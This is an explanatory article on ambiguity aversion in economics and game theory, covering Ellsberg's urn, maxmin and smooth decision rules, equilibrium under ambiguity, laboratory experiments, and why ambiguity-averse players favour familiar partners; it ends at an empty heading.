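# Ambiguity about other agents' behavior and the demand for monitoring, simple contracts and familiar partners

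## Ambiguity about what another player will do

In decision theory and economics, ambiguity is uncertainty in which the decision maker does not know the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Under risk, the probabilities are known, as with a fair die or a roulette wheel. The economist Frank Knight drew a distinction of this kind in 1921. For decades afterwards, many theorists thought it made little difference to behaviour, since a sensible person without statistics would still act as though she had some probability in mind. Much of the uncertainty in ordinary life concerns other people, such as whether a supplier will ship, whether a rival will cut its price, or whether a new employee will work when nobody is looking. Often nobody has good grounds for assigning probabilities to these events, and people who dislike that may change whom they deal with, what they pay to find out and what they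 write into their contracts.

### Ellsberg's urn

The standard evidence that the distinction does matter is a thought experiment by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and the player chooses between bets on its colour, first between I and II and then between III and IV.

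| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III. Each choice looks reasonable alone, but no set of probabilities is consistent with both. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities of the colours. If people choose by probability, preferring I to II implies that they think *r* is greater than *b*, while preferring IV to III implies that they think *b* + *y* is greater than *r* + *y*, and so that *b* is greater than *r*. Risk aversion cannot explain the pattern either, because every bet has the same two prizes, so the utility of money does not affect the comparison.

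Both favoured bets have a known chance of winning, one third for I and two thirds for IV. The chance of winning with II could be anything from zero to two thirds, and with III anything from one third to one. Ambiguity aversion is this preference for known over unknown probabilities, when no single probability estimate can explain it. It conflicts with the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, under which a rational person acts as if she maximised expected utility using a single set of probabilities. It violates the sure-thing principle, the axiom that a payoff common to two options (here the yellow column, which is identical within each pair) should not affect the choice between them.

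Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He put the questions to colleagues, including some of the leading decision theorists of the day, and cited one nearly identical laboratory experiment. Two of his observations still matter. Many people kept to their choices after he showed them the conflict with the axioms, and Ellsberg counted Savage himself in that group, "when last tested by me". Many people also still preferred to bet on red rather than yellow after he took one red ball out of the urn, so the preference was more than a way of breaking ties. *Ambiguity and Social Interaction* (Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper, 2007) reports that later laboratory work found the same pattern, along with a sizeable minority who seek ambiguity out.

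### The maxmin rule and a running example

If these people are not using a probability, they must be doing something else. The best-known answer comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that they published in 1989. Their decision maker has too little information to settle on one probability distribution, so she keeps a whole set of them, *C*. She values an option *f* by its expected utility under whichever member of the set is worst for that option:

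value of *f* = minimum, over all *P* in *C*, of the expected utility of *f* under *P*

She then picks the option with the highest such value, which is why the rule is called "maxmin". In the urn, *C* contains every mix with one third red. If utility equals dollars, bet I is worth 33 and bet II is worth 0, because there may be no black balls. Bet III is worth 33, because there may be no yellow balls, and bet IV is worth 67. She therefore chooses I over II and IV over III, which are the common choices.

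Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms. Under one of these axioms, which they call uncertainty aversion, a person who is indifferent between two options must find a mixture of them at least as good as either. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a bet on black or a bet on yellow counts. Each bet alone is worth 0 to the maxmin player, but the mixture is worth 33 because it wins with probability one third whatever the urn contains. She will therefore pay for arrangements whose value does not depend on a number she doesn't know.

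The same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose a player can enter a deal with a partner she has never met. The deal pays 100 if the partner delivers and 0 if he does not, while staying out pays 40 for certain. Payoffs are in units of utility, so her attitude to risk plays no part. She knows only that the chance of delivery is between 0.3 and 0.8. A maxmin player values the deal at its worst expected payoff, 0.3 × 100 = 30, and stays out. An expected-utility player who settles on the midpoint, 0.55, values the deal at 55 and enters, regardless of how well founded that estimate is.

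But one refusal does not prove ambiguity aversion, because an expected-utility player who put the probability of delivery at 0.35 would stay out too. Offering the other side of the bet, in which the player receives 40 now and pays 100 if the partner delivers, distinguishes the two. The player with the estimate of 0.35 accepts, for an expected gain of 5. The maxmin player refuses again, because the worst probability for this bet is 0.8, which gives her an expected loss of 40. Rajan's (2019) lecture slides, *Ambiguity Aversion*, give the general version for an investor, after the economists Dow and Werlang. If the price of an asset falls inside the range of values that the investor considers possible, the maxmin investor neither buys nor sells. An investor with a single probability takes some position at every price but one. In the deal above, the maxmin player takes neither side of the bet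 for any sure payment between 30 and 80.

The maxmin player therefore acts on 0.3 when she considers the deal and on 0.8 when she considers the bet against it. These numbers look inconsistent if they are read as her beliefs. Ellsberg thought that such a person gives the worst case extra weight because she distrusts her best estimate, not because she expects the worst.

### Softer rules

Considering only the worst case is extreme, and Ellsberg objected that a person who did so would throw away whatever evidence she had about likelihoods. He proposed averaging the expected payoff under her best estimate with the worst expected payoff, weighting the first by her confidence in the estimate. With a confidence of one quarter, the deal is worth 0.25 × 55 + 0.75 × 30, or about 36, and the player stays out. She deals once her confidence passes 0.4. Experience with the partner could raise her confidence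 that far without changing her estimate of 0.55.

*A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) introduced the softer rule that economists now use most. Its decision maker also considers many probabilities possible, but she attaches weights to them, as a manager might trust some experts more than others. She works out the option's expected utility under each probability, then averages the results, counting a shortfall for more than an equal surplus, as a risk-averse person does with money. The more she tilts the average towards the low values, the more averse she is to ambiguity. With no tilt she is an ordinary expected-utility player, and as the tilt grows without limit her choices approach those of the maxmin player.

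Suppose the player in the example gives equal weight to the two ends of the range, so the deal has an expected payoff of either 30 or 80. If she averages the square roots of these numbers and squares the result, the deal is worth about 52 to her and she enters it. If she instead uses a much more curved function, the exponential form with constant ambiguity aversion and a coefficient of 0.1, the deal is worth about 37 and she stays out.

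| How the player decides | Value of the deal | Choice, if staying out pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at 0.55 | 55 | deals |
| Smooth rule, mild aversion | 52 | deals |
| Smooth rule, strong aversion | 37 | stays out |
| Ellsberg's weighted rule, confidence of one quarter | 36 | stays out |
| Maxmin | 30 | stays out |

The smooth rule separates what a person believes about the probabilities from how much she minds not knowing them, while the maxmin rule combines the two. When one maxmin player behaves more cautiously than another, her set of probabilities is wider, but that may be because she has less information, or because she has the same information but less tolerance for ambiguity. Klibanoff and colleagues present this separation as the main advantage of their model. However, the player must hold definite weights over probabilities that she claims not to know, and the original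 axioms require her to rank bets on which probability is the right one. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, instead derived the rule from preferences over more ordinary bets, with special attention to the case where the decision maker believes that enough data would reveal the true probabilities. That assumption may not hold in dealings between people, since a partner's rate of delivery can change while the other side is learning it.

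### Why another player is a special source of ambiguity

Ellsberg's list of things likely to appear ambiguous includes the results of research and development, the performance of a new President and "the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent". The last is strategic ambiguity, a player's ambiguity about what another player will do.

Game theory usually removes uncertainty about other players by assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which every player chooses a best response to what the others do and has correct beliefs about them. Each player then knows what the others will do, or knows the probabilities if someone deliberately randomises. Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2008), in *Granny versus game theorist*, point out that this works at least for games with only one equilibrium, and then ask what happens if players lack confidence in their beliefs about the others. They argue that such doubt is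 plausible when the game happens once and the players have no experience of each other. Two firms that have traded for ten years can base their beliefs on that record, and two strangers who can each work out the other's incentives may reach correct beliefs by reasoning. A player who meets a partner for the first time, and cannot see what he wants or how he decides, cannot form correct beliefs in either way.

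A partner also differs from an urn in ways that make the missing probability harder to estimate. His behaviour may depend on what he expects the player to do, so she needs a view about his view of her, whereas an urn's contents do not depend on how anyone bets. Repeated draws from an urn (with the ball put back each time) reveal its composition, but a partner may honour ten small deals and default on the large one. Kelsey and Le Roux's *Strategic ambiguity and decision-making* reports experiments in which ambiguity affected choices more in games than in urn problems. Ellsberg noticed that a person facing an urn may also wonder whether the experimenter has rigged it, so the two settings overlap, and some of the aversion that urn experiments measure could be suspicion of the experimenter.

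A player may respond to ambiguity about a partner with optimism rather than caution. One who focuses on the best case values the deal at 80 and enters eagerly. The same person may be hopeful in one setting and fearful in another. Eichberger and colleagues allow for both attitudes in their equilibrium under ambiguity, in which players expect each other to play best responses but are not fully confident that they will.

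"Strategic ambiguity" has a second and probably better-known meaning, which is deliberate vagueness. Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Smaldino (2023), in *Strategic Ambiguity in the Social Sciences*, define it as the use of ambiguity to achieve self-interested goals, where a statement is ambiguous if it is open to several interpretations. A government practises it by refusing to say whether it would defend an ally, and a company does so by promising "reasonable efforts" in a contract without defining the phrase. Deliberate vagueness is a property of what somebody says, whereas strategic ambiguity in the game-theoretic sense is a state of somebody's knowledge. Either can occur without the other. For example, everyone may know what an old ally will do even when its statements are vague, and a stranger may remain unpredictable after signing a clear contract.

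Vague wording and unknown probabilities are easy to confuse because one can cause the other. Eichberger and colleagues quote Garret FitzGerald, a former prime minister of Ireland, who said that ambiguity had run through every aspect of the Northern Irish peace process and that the violence would not have been close to ending without it. They take this as support for the view that parties to a conflict cannot form exact probabilities. But FitzGerald's examples include ambiguity about the meaning of the ceasefire, which sounds more like conveniently vague wording than unknown probabilities.

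### Principals, agents and three possible responses

Many dealings with an unpredictable partner involve one party paying another for work. Contract theory calls the payer the principal and the worker the agent. Moral hazard is the problem that the principal sees the result but not the agent's action. In Rajan's example, an entrepreneur raises money from investors and then chooses how hard to work, when effort is a burden to him and no contract can specify it. In the running example, suppose that a careful agent delivers with probability 0.8 and a careless one with probability 0.3. A failure then suggests carelessness but doesn't prove it, since careful agents fail one time in five. In the textbook model, the principal knows these two probabilities and can set the pay accordingly. Under ambiguity, she may not know them, or may not know what else the agent could do.

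Instead of staying out, an ambiguity-averse player might keep to familiar partners. Suppose an old partner delivers with a known probability of 0.45. The maxmin player values dealing with him at 45, which is more than she values either dealing with the stranger or staying out. The expected-utility player chooses the stranger, whom she values at 55. Ellsberg expected this kind of bias towards familiar courses of action, and warned that people's confidence in what they know well may be self-deceptive.

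She might also pay for monitoring, that is, for observing the partner's action or type before or after he acts. Her valuation falls to 30 because the range is wide, so it seems natural that she would pay something to narrow it. She might also write simpler contracts. A party can put a definite value on a contract with different payments for many events only if she can say how likely those events are. She needs to know less to value a flat fee or a fixed share of the output.

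All three are hypotheses, and everyday observation cannot settle them because people have other reasons to do the same things. Old partners may be better, an expected-utility player also pays for useful information, and long contracts cost money to draft. Rajan calls it a vexing problem that models with ambiguity aversion often have much the same implications as models with risk aversion or differing beliefs. A clean test would change only how much the player knows, keeping her best estimate the same. If the range in the example narrows from 0.3–0.8 to 0.5–0.6, the midpoint is still 0.55 and the expected-utility player still values the deal at 55. The maxmin player's valuation rises from 30 to 50, and she now makes the deal instead of staying out.

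## How players act against an opponent they cannot predict

In the running example, the player needed a view only on her partner's chance of delivering. When the partner's choice also depends on what he expects from her, a theory has to specify what she may believe about him. If she may believe anything, almost any behaviour is consistent with the theory, but if her beliefs must be correct, as in a Nash equilibrium, she faces no ambiguity. Since the 1990s, economists have looked for a definition of equilibrium between these two extremes.

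### Equilibrium under ambiguity

James Dow and Sérgio Werlang proposed one of the first definitions in 1994. Their player assigns weights to her opponent's possible actions, as she would with probabilities, but the weights need not add up to one. In the running example, she could give delivery a weight of 0.3 and failure a weight of 0.2, the lowest probabilities she considers possible. The missing 0.5 measures her lack of confidence. An ambiguity-averse player adds the missing weight to the worst outcome, so the deal is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30 to her. The maxmin rule gives the same value, and David Schmeidler proved that the two rules agree for all ambiguity-averse beliefs of this kind.

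Dow and Werlang also defined what such a player expects of her opponent. She expects him to choose from a set of strategies called the "support" of her beliefs, and each of these must be a best response for him, given his own beliefs about her. An equilibrium under ambiguity is a pair of beliefs that meets this condition for both players. If neither player has any doubts, it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When there are doubts, strategies outside the support still affect how each player values her options. Eichberger and Kelsey (2013), in *Optimism and Pessimism in Games*, interpret these as strategies that a player thinks unlikely but cannot rule out, perhaps because she doubts that her opponent is rational or that she has understood the game.

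Dow and Werlang's definition was flawed because it allowed the same beliefs to have several supports. A player who knew nothing about her opponent could count as believing in any one of his strategies. In 2000, Massimo Marinacci defined the support as all strategies with positive weight, which makes it unique but sometimes empty. He also made the amount of ambiguity in a game an explicit parameter, as Eichberger and Kelsey did in a different way that same year. In 2002, Eichberger and Kelsey worked out how the equilibrium changes as ambiguity increases for ambiguity-averse players in symmetric games.

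These models left out people who respond to doubt with hope. Eichberger and Kelsey later extended the definition to cover them, and they often use a simple rule that economists call neo-additive. The player has a best estimate of what her opponent will do, but she does not fully trust it. She values each of her own actions as follows:

V = δα · (worst payoff) + δ(1 − α) · (best payoff) + (1 − δ) · (expected payoff)

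The expected payoff comes from the player's best estimate. The number δ (delta) is the degree of ambiguity, from 0 if she trusts the estimate completely to 1 if she ignores it. The number α (alpha) is her pessimism, the share of her doubt that she assigns to the worst payoff. She assigns the rest to the best payoff. A player with α = 1 is a pure pessimist and behaves like a maxmin player, while one with α = 0 is a pure optimist.

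The running example fits this formula with δ = 0.5 and a best estimate of 0.6 for the probability of delivery. The player gives her estimate half the weight, and the other half could fall on either delivery or non-delivery, so the probability of delivery is between 0.3 and 0.8. If α is her pessimism, she values the deal at 80 − 50α, which is 30 for a pure pessimist and 80 for a pure optimist. She prefers the deal to the sure 40 if α is below 0.8.

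Separating δ from α is useful because they should vary for different reasons. Eichberger and Kelsey (2007), in *Are the Treasures of Game Theory Ambiguous?*, suggest that pessimism may be a personal trait, like a taste for risk, while the degree of ambiguity depends on the situation and should fall as players get to know each other. They also cite Kilka and Weber (2001), who used choices about financial markets to estimate an average δ of 0.52 and an average α of 0.5, which means the average participant was about as hopeful as fearful.

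### A game with a safe action

A game from Eichberger and colleagues' experiment shows how doubt changes behaviour. The player chooses a row and her opponent chooses a column.

| Her action | If he plays X | If he plays Y | If he plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | she gets 71, he gets 69 | she gets 71, he gets 71 | she gets 71, he gets 0 |
| B | she gets 0, he gets 69 | she gets 100, he gets 71 | she gets 100, he gets 0 |
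| C | she gets 3, he gets 73 | she gets 73, he gets 71 | she gets 73, he gets 100 |

Action A gives a player 71 whatever her opponent does. Action B gives her 100 unless he plays X, in which case she gets nothing. In the only Nash equilibrium, she plays B and he plays Y.

She has little reason to expect him to play X. X is his best choice only if he thinks the chance that she will play C is between about 50 and 72 per cent, but C is never her best choice, however likely she thinks X is. If she worries about X, she is worrying that he has misjudged her or doesn't understand the game.

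If she expects him to avoid X but is not certain, and she is a pure pessimist, B is worth 100 × (1 − δ) to her. She switches to A once δ exceeds 0.29. He still does best with Y, so in the equilibrium under ambiguity they earn 71 each. She earns 29 less than she would without her doubts, while he earns the same. If she is partly optimistic, she places some of the weight of her doubt on the payoff of 100, so B is worth 100 × (1 − δα) and she switches to A only if δα exceeds 0.29. With Kilka and Weber's averages, δα is 0.26, so she narrowly prefers B.

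Eichberger and colleagues also used three other versions of the game, which change the payoff from the safe action but keep the order of the payoffs the same. The more the safe action pays, the less doubt it takes for the player to choose it.

| Game | Sure payoff from A | Payoff from B unless he plays X | She leaves B when δα exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 100 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 71 | 100 | 0.29 |
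| 3 | 86 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 97 | 100 | 0.03 |

### When caution lowers actions and when it raises them

In many games the actions are amounts, such as prices, outputs or hours of effort. The effect of ambiguity then depends on whether a higher action by the opponent helps or harms the player, and on whether it makes her want to raise her own action (strategic complements) or lower it (strategic substitutes). An ambiguity-averse player gives extra weight to the opponent's actions that would hurt her, and responds to those. Eichberger and colleagues set out the four resulting cases for such players.

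| If the opponent does more, the player is | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| better off | ambiguity lowers actions (effort in a team, prices of rival shops) | ambiguity raises actions (contributions to a shared good) |
| worse off | ambiguity raises actions (an arms race) | ambiguity lowers actions (outputs of rival producers, claims in bargaining) |

Ambiguity aversion can lead people to do either less or more, depending on how their efforts interact. Suppose two colleagues share a project, and each one's work is more productive if the other works too. A colleague who doubts the other gives extra weight to the possibility that the other will shirk, so she works less. If two neighbours maintain a shared path, each needs to do more when the other does less, so a neighbour with the same doubts does more. Kelsey and Le Roux found in their experiments that ambiguity had opposite effects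 in games of complements, like the project, and games of substitutes, like the path. The theory implies this result when the opponent's action helps the player in both games.

Games with complements often have several Nash equilibria, and Eichberger and Kelsey showed that enough ambiguity leaves only one. A player with little confidence in her estimate of her opponent's behaviour hardly reacts when the estimate changes, so the players' expectations of each other can no longer sustain both a high-activity and a low-activity equilibrium. If the players are pessimistic enough, the remaining equilibrium is no higher than the lowest one without ambiguity, and if they are optimistic enough, it is no lower than the highest one. In one of the experimental games, pessimism can leave both players worse off. Each earns 100 if both choose the risky action, a player who chooses it alone earns nothing,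 and the safe action earns 70. Two pure pessimists play safe once δ exceeds 0.3, even if each expects the other to take the risk, and each then earns 30 less than if both had taken it.

With substitutes, caution can instead make both players better off. Suppose two sellers of the same product each decide how much to produce, at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their total output. Neither would ever produce more than 60, which is what a seller with no rival would choose. In the Nash equilibrium each produces 40, the price is 40 and each earns 1,600. Suppose instead that both are pure pessimists with δ = 0.5. Each puts half the weight on the worst case, in which the other produces 60, and so produces less herself. In the equilibrium under ambiguity each produces 36, the price is 48 and each earns 1,728. With δ = 1 each produces 30 and earns 1,800, and their total output is the same as a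 monopolist's.

Neither seller is trying to restrict competition, but their gain comes at their customers' expense. At δ = 0.5, each values her own position at only 1,296 because she fears a lower price than she actually gets.

Optimism can also help both sides. In Eichberger and Kelsey's short centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue. If the first player stops at once, she gets 1 and the second gets 0. If she continues and he stops, they get 0 and 6. If he continues too, she can stop, which gives them 11 and 5, or continue, which gives them 10 each. In the Nash equilibrium she stops at once because she knows that he would stop at his turn. Pure pessimists would also stop at once. With δ and α both at 0.5, however, he continues because he has some hope of the final 10, and she then stops, so they get 11 and 5.

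### The grandmother and the game theorist

Eichberger and colleagues tested the theory in June 2004 with 54 people at the University of Bonn, all but one of them students. The participants played twelve games: four versions each of a game with complements, a game with substitutes and a game with two equilibria. Eighteen played each game twice, once against a grandmother and once against a game theorist. Another eighteen played only against the grandmother, and the last eighteen played against each other.

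The grandmother and the game theorist were real people who had made their choices a few days earlier. The instructions described the grandmother as an 84-year-old from a village in Saxony who had raised eight children and had some difficulty understanding the experiment. The game theorist was a professor at Bonn who had published in international journals. To prevent learning during the session, the researchers gave no feedback between games, mixed up the order and added small amounts to the payoffs so that similar games looked different. They also made the students memorise digits between games. At the end they paid each student for three games chosen at random.

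The students who faced both opponents felt more doubt about the grandmother than about the game theorist. Of these students, 72 per cent said they could guess the game theorist's behaviour better, and the same share preferred to play against him. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated their certainty about him at 3.3 and about her at 1.6. When asked which of the opponent's actions they had taken into account, the students named more than one in 50 per cent of cases for her and 40 per cent for him. These differences were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

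Their choices also differed in the expected direction, but less clearly.

| Type of game | Cautious action against the grandmother | Cautious action against the game theorist | Significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 36% | 21% | 0.11 |
| Substitutes | 28% | 18% | 0.10 |
| Two equilibria | 55% | 33% | 0.08 |

None of these differences is significant at the 5 per cent level. (The printed shares for the grandmother in the games with two equilibria add up to slightly more than 100 per cent, so one of them must be slightly wrong.) In the games with complements, the students played the Nash action B slightly more often against the grandmother (39 per cent) than against the game theorist (35 per cent), although the researchers had expected the reverse. This happened because 44 per cent of choices against the game theorist were C, which is not a sensible response to any belief about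 him. The researchers suspect that the order of the games affected these choices, since C was most popular straight after games in which it led to the best joint outcome.

The other two groups are harder to reconcile with the idea that grandmothers are especially unpredictable. Students who faced only the grandmother rated their certainty at 2.6, those who faced each other rated it at 2.7, and the two groups made almost identical choices. However, only nine of the students who played each other were in a comparable position, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Students also played more cautiously against the grandmother when she was the only opponent than when they could compare her with the game theorist. Eichberger and colleagues had not expected this, and they speculate that people judge an opponent differently when they have another in mind.

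A bigger problem with reading the results as ambiguity aversion is that swapping a professor for a grandmother probably changes a student's best estimate of what the opponent will do, as well as her confidence in it. Suppose a student thinks that a confused grandmother picks one of her three actions at random. In the game above, B is then worth 67, so even an expected-utility player chooses A. If the student is certain that the professor will avoid X, she plays B against him. She can therefore play differently against the two opponents without being ambiguity averse, because she acts on a single probability each time.

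The researchers also tested whether each student became more cautious against the same opponent as the safe action became more attractive, for example from game 1 to game 4. Students did so against the grandmother in all three types of game, and against each other in two of the three. The shift was not significant in any type against the game theorist. These results fit the theory, but they also fit ordinary doubt about what the opponent will do. An expected-utility player who puts a 5 per cent chance on X values B at 95, so she also plays B in game 3 and A in game 4. Risk aversion would have a similar effect.

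### How many players are ambiguity averse?

Eichberger and colleagues assumed that their students were ambiguity averse because most people are in experiments with urns. Pulford and Colman (2007), in *Ambiguous games*, tested for aversion more directly by having each of 195 participants choose between two games against an unidentified opponent. In one game, the opponent was indifferent between his strategies. In the other, he was one of several types, each with a different strategy that was always best for him, and the player could not see which type he was. Only half of the participants knew that the types were equally likely. Players generally preferred the game with the indifferent opponent.

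This design keeps the player's own prospects equivalent, unlike the comparison between the grandmother and the professor. But it depends on players thinking that an indifferent opponent is equally likely to pick each strategy. If they do, the preference is hard to explain with a single estimate, because they had no reason to think one unknown type was more likely than another.

But people's preferences between games need not carry over to how they act within a game. Ivanov (2011), in *Attitudes to ambiguity in one-shot normal-form games*, classified people by how they acted in games they played only once, and separated their attitude to ambiguity from their attitude to risk and from whether they thought strategically at all. In his main treatment, 32 per cent were ambiguity loving, compared with 22 per cent who were ambiguity averse. The largest group, 46 per cent, were ambiguity neutral,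 meaning that they behaved as if they had a single estimate of how their opponent would play.

If the shares Ivanov found hold more widely, models in which every player is a pessimist describe only a minority of players. A firm that faces a randomly chosen partner should then expect ambiguity neutrality more often than ambiguity aversion. But the shares come from one laboratory study, and they don't show that attitudes are just noise. Calford, in *Uncertainty aversion in game theory*, studied the effect of a player's own attitude to uncertainty separately from the effect of her beliefs about her opponent's attitude, and found that aversion to uncertainty (risk and ambiguity together) correlated with how people played.

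A mixture of hope and fear may also explain results that neither can explain alone. Eichberger and Kelsey applied the neo-additive rule to one-shot games in which Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had found large departures from Nash equilibrium. In one game, player 2 has a safe option that pays 30. His three other options pay at most 50, and each could lose him 100 or more. The safe option is the only one he never uses in any Nash equilibrium, yet about two thirds of the people playing as player 2 chose it. Eichberger and Kelsey calculate that it is his best choice once δα exceeds about 0.10. Of the people playing as player 1, 68 per cent chose an action that could pay 200, although it was the worse reply to the safe option. Pessimism cannot explain that choice, but the rule fits both players' choices when δ and α are both near 0.5.

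However, player 2 does not need to be ambiguity averse to play safe. An expected-utility player would also choose the safe option if he thought the chance of player 1 taking her other action was between 10 and 97 per cent. Of the people in player 1's position, 32 per cent took that action, so playing safe was the best response to how they behaved. Nash equilibrium fails here because it assumes that players predict each other correctly, and ordinary uncertainty is enough to make that assumption false.

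The size of the possible loss matters in another of these games, the traveller's dilemma. Two players each claim between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, and the one who claimed more pays a penalty to the other. Each wants to claim slightly less than the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 180, whatever the penalty. Nearly 80 per cent of people claimed 185 or less when the penalty was 180 cents, but nearly 80 per cent claimed 295 or more when it was 5 cents. Eichberger and Kelsey explain the low claims by a little pessimism and the high ones by a little optimism. Their explanation has the advantage of covering both results with the same kind of player, but theories in which people make mistakes, and make more of them when a mistake loses them little money, could also explain the results.

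### Could an observer tell?

Bade (2007) proved in *Ambiguous Act Equilibria* that, under certain conditions, an observer of a two-player game cannot tell ambiguity-averse players from ambiguity-neutral ones.

Bade's model lets players create ambiguity themselves. In her example, a professor must choose which of two topics to examine. She could roll a die, but she could also base the choice on whether her basil plant has grown more than 300 leaves. Students who know this rule know the professor's strategy, as a Nash equilibrium requires, but they cannot put a probability on either topic unless they know how basil grows. The model therefore allows ambiguity while keeping the usual definition of equilibrium.

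She then assumed that players use expected utility when they know the probabilities, have consistent preferences, prefer an option that is sometimes better and never worse, and are averse to ambiguity. She also assumed that they agree on which events are impossible. Under these assumptions, in two-player games, the same combinations of actions can occur in equilibrium between ambiguity-averse players as in a Nash equilibrium between ambiguity-neutral ones. The result does not cover how often those actions occur.

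The argument works by finding probabilities that would justify each player's behaviour. If an ambiguity-averse player is willing to use several actions in equilibrium, no other combination of her actions can do better against every action her opponent might take. Bade shows that there must then be one set of probabilities for his actions that makes all the actions she is willing to use best responses. An ambiguity-neutral opponent could randomise with those probabilities. The same reasoning gives probabilities for her actions that justify his. Each player's probabilities have to justify the behaviour of only one opponent, so the two sets never conflict.

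With three players, cautious players can reach an outcome that neutral players cannot. In an example that Bade adapts from Robert Aumann, players 1 and 2 can keep to an arrangement that gives everyone 3. Player 3 picks left or right, which makes no difference to his own payoff. If player 1 breaks the arrangement alone, she gets 8 if he picks right and 0 if he picks left. If player 2 breaks it alone, he gets 8 after left and 0 after right. Suppose the chance of left is between one quarter and three quarters. A maxmin player assumes the least favorable chance and values breaking the arrangement at one quarter of 8, which is 2, so both keep to it. Neutral players who share a single estimate cannot both do so, because player 1 keeps to the arrangement only if the chance of left is at least five eighths, and player 2 only if it is at most three eighths. In the only equilibrium outcome for neutral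 players, both break the arrangement and everyone gets 1. Caution therefore makes all three better off here, and an observer could see from their actions whether players 1 and 2 were cautious or neutral.

Bade's theorem seems to contradict the game with the safe action, in which doubt moved a player from B to A. The results differ because Bade assumes that players agree on which events are impossible. In an equilibrium under ambiguity, the player gives some weight to X while her opponent is sure that he will not play it. In Bade's model, both must agree that X is impossible, so she has no reason to leave B. Bade argues that such disagreement, rather than aversion to ambiguity, produces most of what is new in the earlier models. In this game, even an expected-utility player, who has no aversion to ambiguity, chooses A if she mistakenly gives X a 30 per cent chance.

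The disagreement can be very small if the possible loss is large. In a game that Bade takes from Peter Klibanoff, one of Ann's two actions is always better for her. If she uses it, Bob earns 2 from his first action and nothing from his second. If she uses the worse one by mistake, he loses 100 from his first action and earns 4 from his second. A pessimistic Bob who has to pick one action gives up the 2 as soon as δ reaches about 0.02. An expected-utility Bob does the same if he thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that Ann will make this mistake.

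Economists have proposed several equilibrium concepts that differ in how far a player's beliefs may depart from what her opponent does. Bade compares Klibanoff's concept with those of Dow and Werlang, Marinacci, and Kin Chung Lo, applying them all to players who follow the maxmin rule. Every equilibrium under a stricter concept is also an equilibrium under the looser ones.

| Concept, from strictest to loosest | What the player's set of beliefs must satisfy |
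|---|---|
| Nash | It contains only the opponent's true strategy |
| Lo | It contains the true strategy, and every action she thinks possible is a best response for him |
| Marinacci | It contains the true strategy, and every belief in it gives some chance to each action he really uses |
| Dow and Werlang | It contains the true strategy, and no belief in it is confined to only some of the actions he really uses |
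| Klibanoff | It contains the true strategy |

The prediction for the game with the safe action depends on the concept used. X is never a sensible move for the opponent, so under Lo's concept the player cannot consider it possible, and she plays B. Under the three looser concepts, she may consider it possible and play A.

Eichberger and Kelsey replied that Bade's theorem does not apply to their model, for two reasons. First, their model allows a player to give weight to a possibility when it leads to a bad outcome but not when it leads to a good one, which one of Bade's assumptions rules out. Second, Bade assumes that a player finds her own action as ambiguous as her opponent does, whereas their player knows what she will do. Their assumption seems more natural for two strangers who meet once, since a supplier usually knows whether he intends to ship and his customer doesn't. Even with this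 reply, it is still hard in practice to tell whether a cautious choice against a stranger comes from aversion to ambiguity or from a pessimistic estimate of what the stranger will do.

Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji (2020) studied players who are unsure about each other's types, meaning their private information or preferences, rather than directly about each other's actions. Economists have not settled on one concept, and work on the foundations continues, for example in *Location Invariance and Games with Ambiguity* (Hartmann and Kelsey, 2024).

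The concepts matter most when players have little experience of each other. Bade mentions penalty kicks in professional football, where goalkeepers can learn from so many past kicks that they should know the odds of each direction. But even long experience may leave some ambiguity. Eichberger and Kelsey describe a 2012 model by Pierpaolo Battigalli and colleagues in which people play the same game endlessly against a changing series of strangers. The players learn how others respond to the actions they take, but their beliefs about everything else can stay ambiguous, and this can keep them from trying anything new. In the running example, a player who always takes the sure 40 never sees whether strangers deliver, so she has no reason to revise the range that made her stay out.

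## Trusting strangers and preferring familiar partners

A player who deals with the same partner year after year learns a lot about him but no more about strangers than a player who always stays out. If she dislikes ambiguity, this can keep her with him even when her best estimate is that a stranger would do better.

### How experience favours the old partner

Suppose her old partner has delivered in exactly half of their deals, and she considers every probability of his delivering possible unless a standard statistical test would reject it at the 5 per cent level. Her range for him narrows as they make more deals, while her range for a stranger stays at 0.3 to 0.8.

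| Partner | Range for the chance of delivery | Value to a maxmin player | Value to an expected-utility player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 0.30 to 0.80 | 30 | 55 |
| Old partner, 25 deals | 0.30 to 0.70 | 30 | 50 |
| Old partner, 100 deals | 0.40 to 0.60 | 40 | 50 |
| Old partner, 400 deals | 0.45 to 0.55 | 45 | 50 |

The expected-utility player always picks the stranger. The maxmin player prefers the old partner to the stranger after about 25 deals together, but until about 100 deals she would rather stay out than deal with either. After that she deals with the old partner and, by the expected-utility player's reckoning, gives up 5 each time. A maxmin player who can have 40 for certain would not make the first deal, so she needs some other reason to start, such as inheriting a supplier from her predecessor.

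A player who is only mildly averse to ambiguity may still leave her old partner. Suppose she knows from long experience that he delivers 45 per cent of the time. Under the smooth rule, the mildly averse player from the first example values the stranger at 52 and switches, while the strongly averse one values him at 37 and stays. Under the neo-additive rule, with the same numbers as before, a player stays only if her pessimism α is above 0.7, so a player with Kilka and Weber's average of 0.5 switches. A pure optimist would leave even a partner known to deliver 75 per cent of the time, because the stranger might deliver 80 per cent.

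### Keeping to what one has tried

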